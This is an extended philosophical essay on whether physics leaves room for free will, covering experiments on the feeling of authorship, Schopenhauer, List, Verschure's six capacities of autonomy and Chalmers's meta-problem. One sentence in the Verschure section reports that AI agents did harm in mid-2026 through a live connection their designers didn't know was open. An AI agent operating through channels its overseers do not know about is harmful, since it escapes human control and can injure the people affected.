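The wording probably explains part of this. During the lesson, the researchers said that under causal completeness Obama's decision "had to happen". In most of the studies, they later asked whether, if causal completeness is true, people "couldn't really have chosen differently". Someone could agree because she remembered the lesson, whatever her choice had felt like. In the sled study, the researchers avoided this by asking whether there was something mistaken about how the decision had felt. The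 average answer was 4.93, the lowest for any of the choices but still above the midpoint.

Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, add that someone who has just had a lesson on determinism may no longer recall her choice as it seemed at the time. She may also have misunderstood the lesson. They cite a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in which people passed a simple test on determinism and still misunderstood it. About 95 per cent of one group agreed with at least one statement implying that thoughts and desires have no effect in a deterministic world. Honma and Inarimori also think the question about the bonus didn't test the view it was meant to test. Some compatibilists explain the openness of a choice as Alice's uncertainty about which cup she will choose, not about what is in the cups.

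Honma and Inarimori take a more basic problem from the philosopher Terry Horgan. It is easy to confuse not experiencing a choice as determined with experiencing it as *not* determined. Someone looking at a distant lighthouse sees neither that it has a staircase inside nor that it lacks one. Richard Holton suggests a related mistake. Alice may correctly notice that her beliefs and desires don't settle which drink she will have, and conclude that nothing does.

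Deery and colleagues don't treat their results as evidence that our choices are undetermined. The results concern what people believe about their experience, and even a unanimous belief could be wrong.

### When the feeling of authorship goes wrong

When we choose, we usually feel that we are the ones acting, and psychologists have found ways to make this feeling mistaken. Daniel Wegner thought that we infer it from clues. Nahmias (2005) explains that Wegner applied Hume's account of causation to the will. On Wegner's view, we feel that a thought caused an action if the thought came just before the action and matched it, and we are aware of no other likely cause.

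In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) tested this with an experiment called "I Spy". A participant and a second person secretly working for the researchers put their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over pictures of objects, stopping every half minute or so, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word for it 30, five or one seconds before the stop, or one second after. People felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard it at the other two times.

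Wegner and others later found the same kind of error without an accomplice. In 2004, he reported a study with Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers in which people tried to stop a moving square on a screen, which the computer could also stop. They felt more responsible for the stop if the researchers had primed them with the position where the square stopped. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues asked people to put a voodoo hex on someone. Those whom the researchers had first led to think badly of the victim were more likely to believe they had harmed him. In another of their studies, spectators who had first formed positive thoughts about a basketball player's shots were more likely to believe they had influenced his success.

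The I Spy result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the participant's hand was on the board and moved with the cursor. She took part in the stop even when the accomplice forced it. If she said she had partly intended a joint movement, she may have been nearly right.

The opposite mistake, doing something without feeling that one is doing it, is harder to explain away. *Mind's Best Trick* describes groups of people who gathered round a light table and waited for it to move. It often did, sometimes circling the room, which amazed them and led many observers to credit spirits. The physicist Michael Faraday measured the force between their hands and the table, and found that they were pushing it themselves. In *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, Wegner accounts for such cases by saying that an action can feel unwilled if no matching thought came first.

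None of this shows that the sense of authorship is usually wrong. A smoke alarm is worth having even though burnt toast can set it off. But if we infer authorship from clues, we don't directly observe ourselves causing our actions. This is a serious problem for the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who defends a view like Chisholm's partly because it "captures the way we experience our own activity". Alice would have the same clues, and so presumably the same feeling, whether she caused the movement as an unmoved mover or a chain of events in her brain produced it.

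Stoica's fourth step still holds despite these experiments, because people can get an idea from a misleading experience. He says his point holds whether the experience of free choice is "illusory or not". But if the experience is misleading, we would need other evidence that the idea is true of us.

The experiments also concern who moved something, which is different from who decided. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) argues that psychologists have rarely tried to measure the experience of having made a decision. Most study people's sense of control over their movements and what those movements cause. Some ask people directly. Others rely on the fact that people judge the time between pressing a button and hearing a tone to be shorter when they pressed it voluntarily. The two methods often disagree, and people may judge the time to be shorter because they expect the tone,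 not because they feel in control. Psychologists therefore have no agreed way to measure the experience on which Stoica's argument depends.

### Schopenhauer's prize essay

In the 1830s, the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences set a prize question on whether self-consciousness can prove that the human will is free. In 1838, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer submitted an essay arguing that it cannot, and he won the prize the following January.

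Schopenhauer used "self-consciousness" to mean a person's awareness of her own willing, including her emotions. If Alice consults hers, she finds that she can do what she wills, so if she wills to have tea, she will have it unless something stops her. But the society wanted to know whether the will itself is free, which here means whether Alice could have *willed* tea this morning instead of coffee. She is aware of her willing but not of whatever produced it. If she says she could have willed tea had she wanted to, the same question arises about that want.

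Schopenhauer imagines a man standing in the street at six in the evening, after work. The man tells himself that he could go for a walk, climb the tower to see the sunset, or run out of the city gate and never return. He thinks all of this is up to him, and that he is acting just as freely when he goes home to his wife. Schopenhauer compares him with water that believes that it could make high waves, rush downhill or boil away, and that it is choosing to lie still in the pond. Water can do all those things, but only in a storm, on a slope or over a fire.

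The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the man, unlike water, can think about the tower and change his mind. A compatibilist would say this ability makes him free. But Schopenhauer is right about the prize question. The man could climb the tower in the sense that he would if he wanted to enough. He can't tell from introspection whether he could have wanted to with everything else the same.

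This may also explain why the modern surveys disagree. If people learn from experience only that they can do what they will, they have to add an assumption to answer a question about identical conditions, and the wording of the question can influence which assumption they add.

Schopenhauer went further and argued that Alice could *not* have willed otherwise. He held that every change has a cause that makes it necessary, and that a person's acts follow from an inborn character and the strongest motive. This conclusion depends on universal causation and doesn't follow from the limits of self-consciousness. He thought a world without universal causation was hardly conceivable, but physicists have since proposed theories in which wavefunctions collapse at random, and they don't know whether such theories describe our world. Because people feel responsible for what they do, Schopenhauer also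 concluded that the will is free in its inner nature, outside the world of causes, which is clearly a metaphysical assumption in Stoica's sense.

### Gisin's certainty

Gisin draws the opposite conclusion from inner experience. He writes that he enjoys free will, that he knows this "much more than anything else", and that no equation could tell him he is wrong. His argument has this form:

1. Gisin is free.
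2. If determinism is true, nobody is free.
3. So determinism is false.

Gisin is surer that he has free will than that the Schrödinger equation is complete, so he rejects its completeness. This is a respectable kind of argument. If someone showed Alice a proof that she has no hands, she would do better to look for the mistake than to believe it.

The second premise, incompatibilism, needs an argument like van Inwagen's, because Gisin doesn't know it by introspection. Compatibilists can be as certain as Gisin that they make decisions and still reject the premise. For example, *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* in The New Atlantis also starts from the first-person point of view and says that we will never find freedom if we leave it out, but it concludes that free will is compatible with a deterministic material world.

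Gisin could make the second premise true by definition if "free" meant that nothing had settled his choice in advance. But he would then need to know that the first premise is true in that sense, and Schopenhauer's objection would apply. People can sometimes observe that something is missing. Alice can see that there is no coffee in the jar because she would see it if there were any. Similarly, Gisin could observe that nothing had settled his choice only if he would have noticed something settling it. But nobody feels nerve cells at work, and the people round the table didn't notice that they were pushing it.

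An example from Locke makes the same point. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where a friend he has longed to see is waiting, and locks the door. The man wakes and gladly stays. If asked, he would say he could leave whenever he liked, and nothing in his experience would show him he was wrong.

Feeling free might still be some evidence against determinism. Suppose someone initially thinks that determinism is as likely as not, and that people would feel free in 99 out of 100 indeterministic worlds but in only 50 out of 100 deterministic ones. Feeling free should then make her favour indeterminism by about two to one. To favour it by 99 to one, she would have to think that people feel free in only one out of 100 deterministic worlds.

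Nobody has given a good reason to think that people are more likely to feel free if they have free will than if they don't. According to *Free Will and Physics*, the laws of classical physics may be able to account for our experience of deciding. Gisin would presumably have written the same article in a Bohmian or many-worlds universe. If people are equally likely to feel free either way, the feeling doesn't change the probability that they have free will.

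Gisin also cites work in physics against determinism, including his own argument about the infinite digits of real numbers. That work may be right, but his feeling of freedom doesn't add support to it.

In reply to Gisin, Stoica says that all he knows about free will is his own experience of it. He allows that this could be compatibilist freedom that feels libertarian, or a complete illusion. He concludes that many-worlds is compatible with free will, whatever that is, as long as people in it can have the same experience of freedom as they would under other interpretations. This standard is too low for anyone who wants to know whether we are free, because a world where everybody felt free but nobody was would also meet it.

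## Whether decisions can be identified from outside

Chemists identify water and biologists identify organisms, although neither term appears in the laws of particles and fields. These identifications aren't considered metaphysical, and chemists don't need to know about inner experience to identify water. If scientists can identify decisions in the same way, Stoica's third step wrongly treats "Alice decided" as a metaphysical assumption.

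### Defining water and defining a decision

A functional definition picks something out by its causes and effects. A chemist could define water this way as whatever falls as rain, fills lakes, dissolves salt and boils at 100 degrees at sea level. She then finds that molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom do all this. These molecules attract one another strongly for their size, which explains why water stays liquid at temperatures where most substances with such small molecules are gases. Once she knows this, she can find the water in Alice's kettle from a complete list of particles, even though "water" isn't on the list.

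Esfeld, who thinks that laws only summarise what particles do, treats heat and organisms in the same way. He writes that it would be odd to believe in a special heat substance when the motion of molecules accounts for everything heat does, and just as odd to believe in a vital force now that molecular biologists can explain how organisms reproduce. He adds that the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1972 how to define mental terms functionally. For example, wanting coffee could be the state that tiredness and the smell of coffee usually cause, and that makes Alice go to the jar if she believes it contains coffee. Because this definition mentions a belief, which also needs defining, Lewis defined all the mental terms together by their places in one network of causes and effects.

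On a simple functional definition, a system decides if it represents at least two options, compares them by some standard, and does one of them because of how the comparison came out. Suppose a brain scientist finds one group of nerve cells in Alice that stands for coffee and another that stands for tea, and the activity of each group depends on how she slept and what her doctor told her. If Alice reaches for the tea morning after morning when the scientist damps the coffee group, she meets the definition. A knee jerk involves no comparison of options, so it is not a decision.

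The scientist could do all this without ever having decided anything. Her claim could also turn out to be false, since damping the cells might not change what Alice drinks. She has added a definition to the record of Alice's brain, just as the chemist added one to the list of particles. That addition doesn't make decisions metaphysical any more than it makes rain metaphysical.

The definition may be too broad, because a chess program also meets it. Philosophers and scientists who accept the general approach disagree about what else a decider needs.

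### Prediction as the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thing is an agent if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as one. This means working out what it believes and wants, and what it would then be rational for it to do. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and distinguished it from making predictions using physics or knowledge of what a thing was designed to do. Nobody can work out a chess computer's next move from the currents in its chips, but a good player can often predict it by supposing that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Treating a falling stone as eager to reach the ground doesn't help, because we can already predict everything it will do from gravity.

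This makes agency checkable by other people, but it also seems to make it depend on the limits of whoever is checking. A being who could calculate the path of every particle in Alice's kitchen would have no need to think of her as wanting anything. It would be strange if that being's ability to predict her meant that Alice was not an agent.

Christian List compares two taxi rides in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He asks one driver to take him to Victoria Station, and the next day he asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both drivers take him where he asked. Even with a record of every particle on both trips, it would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms what the two events had in common. It is easy once we say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. We can then also predict what a third driver would do. So a being that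 tracked every particle but never used the idea of an intention would miss something real.

### List's case for real choices

List defines free will by three conditions. The person must be an agent with goals, must have alternatives to choose from, and must act as she does because of her mental states. He agrees with the sceptics that nobody will find these things in fundamental physics. But nobody will find unemployment in quantum mechanics either, he says, and it would be absurd to conclude that everyone has a job. His argument has this form:

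1. Our best explanations of human behaviour treat people as agents who choose between alternatives and whose intentions cause their actions. We can't do without this in explaining behaviour, and it is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations can't do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we have good reason, at least for now, to think it is real.
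3. So we have good reason, at least for now, to think that people really are such agents.

Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories include them, and List has the same kind of reason for believing that people make choices. He could turn out to be wrong, as physicists could, and he says he would have to give up his conclusion if psychologists' best theories of behaviour no longer treated people as making choices.

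He argues that intentions cause actions because they make the difference to whether the actions happen. Very many arrangements of Alice's nerve cells would have amounted to wanting coffee this morning. She would still have had coffee with a slightly different one of these arrangements, but not if she hadn't wanted it. So her wanting coffee made the difference, rather than the exact arrangement of her cells. He thinks the build-up in Libet's experiment doesn't make the difference either, partly because people can still abandon a movement after the build-up has begun.

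More surprisingly, List thinks Alice can have alternatives even if physics is deterministic. Suppose the psychological state of being undecided can consist in either of two brain states, U1 and U2, and the laws of physics lead from U1 to coffee and from U2 to tea. A scientist who describes brain states finds only one possible future from each. But a psychologist who describes Alice as undecided finds that she sometimes goes on to choose coffee and sometimes tea. List concludes that determinism can be true of the brain and false of the person, and he calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism".

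An obvious objection is that the psychologist is only ignorant, since she could predict the coffee if she knew that Alice was in U1. List replies that the difference between U1 and U2 isn't a psychological fact, and that we should judge whether psychology is deterministic by psychological facts alone. He adds that there may be no most basic level of description. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could have endless levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, so that no level settled whether the world was deterministic.

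List's account may not satisfy a libertarian. The description "someone threw a die" is compatible with six results, even though the die's exact spin may determine that it lands on four. List doesn't have to call the die free, since it has no intentions, but Alice's case is otherwise similar. She was in U1 this morning, and the laws don't lead from U1 to tea. A libertarian thinks she could have had tea with *all* the conditions the same, whereas List's alternatives exist only if we leave out her exact physical state. He thinks we should leave it out because "option" is a word from psychology, but the libertarian will say that he has changed the question.

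The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether psychologists need people to have real alternatives, or only to believe they have them. List answers that researchers who study decisions already separate the options a person has from those she considers. If Alice has forgotten the tea at the back of the cupboard, it is still an option. This answers Rosen well, but a compatibilist can also explain why the tea is an option: Alice would get it if she chose it, which can be true even if she was never going to choose it. So the success of psychology supports List's claims about agency and intentions better than his claim about open alternatives.

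List's account of agency and intentions already troubles Stoica. If List is right, the evidence that Alice acts on intentions is that we can't explain her behaviour otherwise, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's experience of choosing.

### The person inside the physics

In *Thou Art Physics* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people find determinism threatening because they picture two arrows pointing at the future, one from "me" and one from "physics", so that if physics fully determines the future, there is nothing left for me to do. He redraws the picture with "me" inside "physics". It would be silly to ask whether Alice's hand picked up the cup or only her fingers and thumb did, because we can see that fingers and a thumb make up a hand. We can't see atoms making up a person, so people ask whether Alice or her atoms chose the coffee and don't notice that the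 question is just as silly.

Yudkowsky calls his position "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and control require determinism, at least in some places. This is close to what Stoica means by compatibilism. Strictly, control requires only reliability. If Alice's hand did what she intended all but once in a million times, she would control it well enough. Treating Alice as part of the physics also doesn't answer van Inwagen, because his argument doesn't assume that she and physics compete.

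In *Why free will is beyond physics*, the science writer Philip Ball (2021) objects to the idea, which Yudkowsky accepts, that physics determines our choices. Ball agrees that everything consists of particles but thinks causes don't reduce to physics in the same way. For example, "conditions in the Big Bang" is a useless answer to what caused chimpanzees to exist. The proper answer is about environments, mutations and natural selection. He thinks free will is likewise a matter for psychology and the study of the brain, so microphysics can't rule it out.

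Ball overstates his case when he says that psychology would be close to pseudoscience if nobody ever truly made a choice. Under determinism, Alice's wants would still be among the steps that lead to her coffee, so a psychologist who tracked them would have good reason to predict her behaviour from them. But he is right that the Big Bang is a poor explanation of what someone has for breakfast. He also turns Stoica's complaint against the sceptics. In his view, people who accept that we appear to make choices but claim, without any possible proof, that we really don't are the ones doing metaphysics.

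In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Jenann Ismael looks at how a system is organised, and distinguishes systems that merely organise themselves from systems that govern themselves. A flock of birds can turn together although nothing in the flock has a picture of the whole. A person gathers what she sees and remembers into a single model of the world that includes herself, and uses it to direct her body. Ismael's account sometimes gives a different result from Dennett's test. We might predict a flock's movements quite well by supposing that it wants to avoid a hawk, but on her account the flock still wouldn't govern itself.

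### Six capacities to measure

In November 2026, the psychobiologist Paul Verschure proposed a much more detailed account of the organisation that free will requires. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) argues that free will is a kind of control, which evolved because animals had to deal with other animals whose intentions they couldn't see. It comes in degrees and has six necessary parts. RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a news item from a Spanish university network, illustrates the six parts with the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

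| Capacity | What the person with the wallet does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss | She only reacts to what is in front of her |
| Endogenous drive | Considers her own needs, such as getting to work on time | She has no goals of her own |
| Leeway | Thinks of looking for the owner, going to the police or posting a notice | She only ever has one option |
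| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and doesn't keep the money | She acts on whichever impulse wins |
| Diachronic integrity | Stays true to the honesty she has shown for years | She drops her plans at the first distraction |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as her own | She acts but doesn't take the action to be hers |

*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026) gives formulas for measuring these. Diachronic integrity, for example, is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how far ahead an agent thinks as a fraction of how far it could, the fraction by which it narrows the spread of options it is considering, and the coherence of its plans. If an agent thinks six steps ahead when it could think ten, the first number is 0.6. If the spread of options shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 as it does so,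 the second is 0.75. With a coherence of 0.9, its integrity is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.41. An agent that ends up no closer to a decision than when it started scores zero, however far ahead it thinks.

Experiential ownership also has a formula, a weighted average of how well an action kept to the agent's goal and how well the movement matched the agent's prediction. The match with prediction counts for more as the goal gets closer. Suppose Alice is two steps from her coffee, a distance at which both count equally. She is on course for her goal, which scores 1, but her hand is off target by twice the error she normally tolerates, which scores 0.5. Her ownership of the action is then 0.75.

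Verschure also proposes a test, ESRA, that doesn't rely on behaviour alone. The tester starts by assuming that a system has no autonomy, then interferes with one internal quantity at a time and checks whether the others change as predicted before the behaviour does. If the behaviour is right but the internal changes don't occur, the system is only mimicking autonomy. Hadley's clockwork figure, with someone else's decisions cut into its wheel, would fail. The theory also makes predictions that could be wrong, for instance that removing the influence of social norms should eliminate self-governance but not ownership.

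So far nobody has run the full test on any person, animal or machine. Verschure nevertheless compares current AI systems with his definitions and concludes that none comes close to having all six capacities. People supply the systems' goals and norms, and the variety in their answers comes from random sampling, not from a history of their own. He holds humans entirely responsible for the harm AI agents did in mid-2026 through a live connection that their designers didn't know was open. His conclusion about AI systems comes mainly from comparing descriptions, so the full test could still contradict it.

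That comparison depends largely on the requirement that a drive be the agent's own. A machine fails if it pursues a goal that its makers gave it, but Alice passes although evolution gave her thirst, because Verschure argues that thirst serves to keep alive the body that feels it. This is a real difference, but a hard incompatibilist will point out that neither of them chose their goals. Verschure's criticism of Dennett has a similar weakness. He objects that in Dennett's account random variation partly determines which options occur to a person, and he replaces this with a deterministic process that depends on the person's history, which the person didn't choose either.

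### A theorem about agents

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, use a much shorter definition. An agent must be able to

1. build a model of the world, including its own place in it;
2. use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions; and
3. reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

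Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5, or −3. If the bus is worth more than that to her, she should take it.

To compare the two, she has to use her model at least twice, once for walking and once for the bus, so in effect she needs two copies of it. Copying is easy in a computer or a brain, but the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copies "up" perfectly, giving two ups, and "down" perfectly, giving two downs. It then receives a particle whose amplitude is 0.8 for up and 0.6 for down. Quantum laws are linear, so the device acts on each part separately and produces two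 ups with amplitude 0.8 and two downs with amplitude 0.6. Two genuine copies would have amplitudes of 0.64 for two ups, 0.36 for two downs, and 0.48 for each of the two mixed cases (one up and one down), but the device never produces a mixed case.

Imperfect copies don't help much. Physicists measure how well a copy matches its original on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best method for making two equally good copies of an unknown particle scores 5/6 for each, while keeping the original and using a random particle as the "copy" would average 3/4. The best method's score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows, so an agent with more options would have a worse model of each.

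Adlam and colleagues also show that the third condition fails even if the environment supplies as many copies as the agent wants. An operation that picks the better action in clear cases is linear, so it will carry out a mixture of the actions in intermediate cases. They conclude that a system can be an agent only if it has parts that behave classically, with states that other parts can copy reliably. Brains have such parts, and so do people in the many-worlds interpretation. Gambini, who thinks the conscious subject is an entangled system in the brain, would have to say where the copying happens. The theorem doesn't apply to Kastner's bacterium, because it measures its molecules and so isn't purely quantum in Adlam and colleagues' sense.

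This counts against a strong reading of Stoica's argument. Adlam and colleagues defined agency, then used physics to prove that certain kinds of matter can't have it, without referring to anyone's experience. Stoica could reply that he always allowed physics to limit the possible answers. He could also point out that the proof reduces what the agent wants to a particular quantum state that it tries to produce.

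### Choosing the definition

Adlam and colleagues mention a robot taxi that scores possible routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the best one. It appears to meet their three conditions, but it doesn't meet Verschure's, because its goals come from its makers. For List, the answer would depend on whether we could explain its driving without supposing that it chooses. Part of this difference is that Adlam and colleagues are defining agency, not free will. But even if all of them knew every detail of the taxi's circuits, they could still disagree about whether it was free, because it is harder to observe which definition is right than whether the taxi fits one.

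People often appeal to experience to justify their definitions. Adlam and colleagues chose their conditions to capture the agency that "we ourselves manifest in everyday deliberation". Their evidence includes an experiment in which people felt most strongly that they were acting when they had alternatives with different outcomes. Verschure took his six capacities from the history of philosophy, which he describes as a long experiment in which people tested ideas about free will partly against intuition. So Stoica seems to be right that inner experience plays a part, but only in deciding what to look for.

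Water is again a good comparison. The people who first decided what counted as water drank it and washed in it, and chemists were still able to improve on their idea. Ice and steam do few of the things that lake water does, but chemists found that all three consist of the same molecules, which gave them a reason to count ice and steam as water. The same could happen with decisions. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and others that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in a complex environment must have an accurate model of that environment, however it was built or trained. If more results like this show that the parts of deciding occur together, scientists will have a reason to group them that doesn't come from how deciding feels.

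It is harder to see how this could work for the word "free". Scientists might measure exactly how much leeway Alice has, but no measurement would show how much she needs in order to be free.

### What the definitions may leave out

Some people will think that all these definitions leave out the person who decides. If a machine passed Verschure's test on all six capacities, one could still ask whether being that machine felt like anything, and whether its choices belonged to anybody. Verschure gives each action a score for "experiential ownership", but the score measures only whether the system treats the action as its own, and he sets aside how this feels. He thinks that philosophers who insist on the question have made their view impossible to test, and that regulators can't apply a criterion nobody can measure. His theory, he writes, doesn't deny experience but "denies experience a veto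 over measurement". His argument is a good reason for a regulator to use the six capacities, but it doesn't show that they are what people mean by free will.

Esfeld helps to locate this disagreement by asking whether we can define a thing functionally in terms of particles and their movements. If we can, as with water, we don't need to add it to our list of what basically exists. Otherwise, we must add it as something just as basic as the particles, even if it appears only in brains and only recently in the history of the universe. He thinks calling a thing "emergent" doesn't avoid the choice, since we can still ask whether a functional definition captures what has emerged.

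List calls free will emergent and denies that mental properties are physical. His main argument is that if a brain has infinitely many possible states, there are far more sets of states than sentences to describe them, so it would be very exceptional for a sentence of physics to pick out exactly the states that amount to wanting coffee. This is less convincing than it looks, because the sets that interest us aren't random. In any case, a functional definition doesn't have to list the states, just as we can define a clock as a device for keeping time without listing every possible clock. So List's agents could pass Esfeld's test without List having to add anything basic to the world.

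Esfeld thinks that consciousness and rationality may both fail the test. They would fail it in different ways. Suppose Alice's doctor has told her to avoid coffee, but she drinks it anyway because she reasoned badly about the risk. A functional description can include her reasoning and its effect on her hand, but it is much less clear how it could include the fact that she *ought* to have had tea. If choosing freely means being able to respond to good reasons, then a definition of free choice needs a standard for good reasons, and a list of causes and effects may not supply one. Stoica would then be right that we add something when we say that Alice chose freely, but it wouldn't have to come from inner experience.

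Stoica is right about that as well only if no functional definition can capture the experience of choosing and that experience is part of what choosing is. He seems prepared to accept what Esfeld's test would then require, since he already holds that there is more to matter than its structure. Others accept only the first claim. On Chalmers's view, for example, a scientist might find every one of Alice's decisions in her brain and still not know what it was like for her to make them.

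## Whether physics can explain our reports of choosing

Alice could tell the scientist what it was like. Suppose she says, "I nearly had tea, but I chose coffee freely." Her body produces these words: muscles push air through her throat, and chains of nerve cells drive the muscles. If the laws of physics account for each of these movements, they account for her saying that she chose freely. Someone could do the calculation without asking whether she chose freely or felt anything. This is a serious problem for Stoica, who calls experience "our only source of information that there is free will".

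The objection goes like this:

1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Alice's saying "I chose freely" is a physical event.
3. So her saying it has a sufficient physical cause.
4. So she would have said it whether or not she chose freely, and whether or not she had any experience of choosing.
5. If someone would say a thing whether or not it was true, her saying it is no evidence for it.
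6. So Alice's saying "I chose freely" is no evidence that she did, or that it felt that way to her.

Philosophers call the first premise the causal closure of the physical. If some events are partly random, the premise must instead be that physical causes fix the chances of every physical event, which makes little difference to the rest of the argument.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 without a further assumption. Chalmers (2018) uses the example of a table in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. A scientist could explain why Alice believes there is a table in her kitchen by describing only her nerve cells. Her belief is still good evidence of a table, because the table helped make those cells fire. So what matters is whether the thing Alice reports is among the causes, perhaps under another name, even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

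On a compatibilist account, Alice's freedom helps to explain her report of choosing. She wanted coffee, nobody forced her, and these facts helped to cause both her drinking it and her later description. If her flatmate had poured it down her throat, she would have said something else. But if she means what Chisholm meant, that she herself caused a brain event which no earlier event caused, she would have said the same words had the event happened by chance, or had earlier events determined it without her noticing. The objection is therefore much stronger against libertarian reports than against compatibilist ones. It also leaves open whether the *experience* of choosing affected what she said.

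### Chalmers's paradox

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, called this difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He argued that nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts. But he expected physical processes to explain behaviour, including what people say about experience, so they would explain why he says he is conscious without explaining why he is conscious.

He illustrated it with zombies, which in philosophy are physically identical to people but have no experience. Zombie Alice hesitates between the two jars, makes coffee, and says it felt as though she could have gone either way. She isn't lying, since her brain is in the same state as Alice's, but she felt nothing.

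Chalmers held that Alice is directly acquainted with her experience and that this justifies her belief in it, whatever caused her to speak. He therefore didn't conclude that she might be a zombie for all she knows. Even philosophers who like the idea of acquaintance find it hard to use. In *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), Joseph Levine says it is unclear how our acquaintance with what we experience can serve as data for a theory of experience. Acquaintance also helps less with free will than with pain. Alice might be directly acquainted with its *seeming* that she could have tea, but nobody thinks she is directly acquainted with the laws of nature or the state of her nerve cells, on which the truth of a libertarian claim depends.

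In 2018, Chalmers turned the paradox into a research programme. The "hard problem" of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience. The "meta-problem" is to explain why we think there is a hard problem, and why people say things like "it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the easy problems, because these reports are behaviour. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have written a simple program that produces reports about itself structured somewhat like ours, and Chalmers says most people would deny that it is conscious. A similar program could presumably report that its choices were free.

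*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) offers one of many proposed solutions. It argues that people badly want others to understand them, and invented mime, language and art to make their inner states public. It adds that they came to expect to be understood perfectly, and that this inflated expectation keeps the hard problem alive. Even if that is right, it may not help much to explain experience itself. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that explaining the reports will probably leave the hard problem as hard as before.

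Free will has its own meta-problem of explaining why we think we could have done otherwise. Stoica sketches an answer on behalf of physicalists. Our ancestors had to care about themselves to survive, and it helped if they treated whatever their bodies did under the laws of physics as their own doing. On this account, the sense of free will is a useful illusion. If biologists could support this account with evidence, they would have explained, without assuming that Alice chose freely, why she says she did.

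### Reports as evidence of belief

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett proposed a way to study what people say about their minds without first deciding whether they are right. He called it heterophenomenology, roughly the study of someone else's experience from outside. The researcher records the sounds a person makes and interprets them as sincere statements. She accepts the statements as authoritative about how things seem to the person, but not about what is going on inside, and then looks for whatever in the brain would explain why things seem that way. Dennett compared her to an anthropologist who can write down everything her hosts believe about a forest god without converting to their religion or calling them liars.

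Under this method, Libet's finding about the urge to move would be that a student *believed* she first felt the urge when the spot was at a certain place on the dial. Scientists would have to explain the belief, and might do so without supposing that the urge became conscious at an exact moment.

The method partly rescues Stoica's second step, that repeatable experiments show only how matter behaves. Libet's experiment seemed an exception because the researchers had to trust what students said about their experience. With Dennett's method, they only have to trust that the students meant what they said. But the method weakens the fifth step, in which we credit other people with decisions because we take them to be like us. The researcher has to treat the student as someone with beliefs, and Dennett thinks she can justify this by how well it predicts what the student does.

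Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish go further. As illusionists, they think experience seems to have special inner qualities but doesn't. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify our continued confidence in consciousness once scientists have explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would need extravagant metaphysics, such as a separate mental substance, and that it is much simpler to conclude that nothing is left to explain.

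Chalmers, who isn't an illusionist, rejects the common reply that illusionists contradict themselves because an illusion is itself an experience. Many people wrongly judge that they see sharp detail right to the edges of their vision. Their mistake is a false judgment, and it doesn't require an experience of the missing detail. An illusionist can say the same about all experience.

Chalmers's own reply is shorter. He argues that the strongest form of illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. The illusionist will answer that her theory predicts he would find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says that his evidence is the pain, not his finding it obvious. Neither side seems able to persuade the other from here, though people in pain will probably side with Chalmers. The feeling of freedom is much easier to doubt than pain,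 because a free choice is supposed to involve more than a feeling.

### Whether known physics leaves any room

All of this assumes that the physical causes of Alice's words are sufficient. Sean Carroll argues for this in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021). He starts from the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It includes an equation for how any collection of the known particles behaves, provided they aren't near a black hole and don't collide too violently.

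Experiments have confirmed the theory for collisions in which particles exchange up to a hundred billion electron volts of energy. The chemical reactions in a living body involve less than a hundred electron volts. For the energies in Alice's brain to fall outside the theory's range, physicists would have to be wrong about that range by a factor of more than a billion. Undiscovered particles and forces may exist, but Carroll argues that experiments would already have found any that affect atoms strongly enough to influence behaviour.

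In the Core Theory, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location, so arranging matter in a complicated way doesn't change the laws the electron follows. Carroll says in a blog post, *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, that it makes no difference whether the electron is in a nail, a brain or the space between the stars. A brain also isn't crowded by the standards of particle physics. If we divided one into cubes two ten-billionths of a centimetre across, a natural length for an electron, there would be fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

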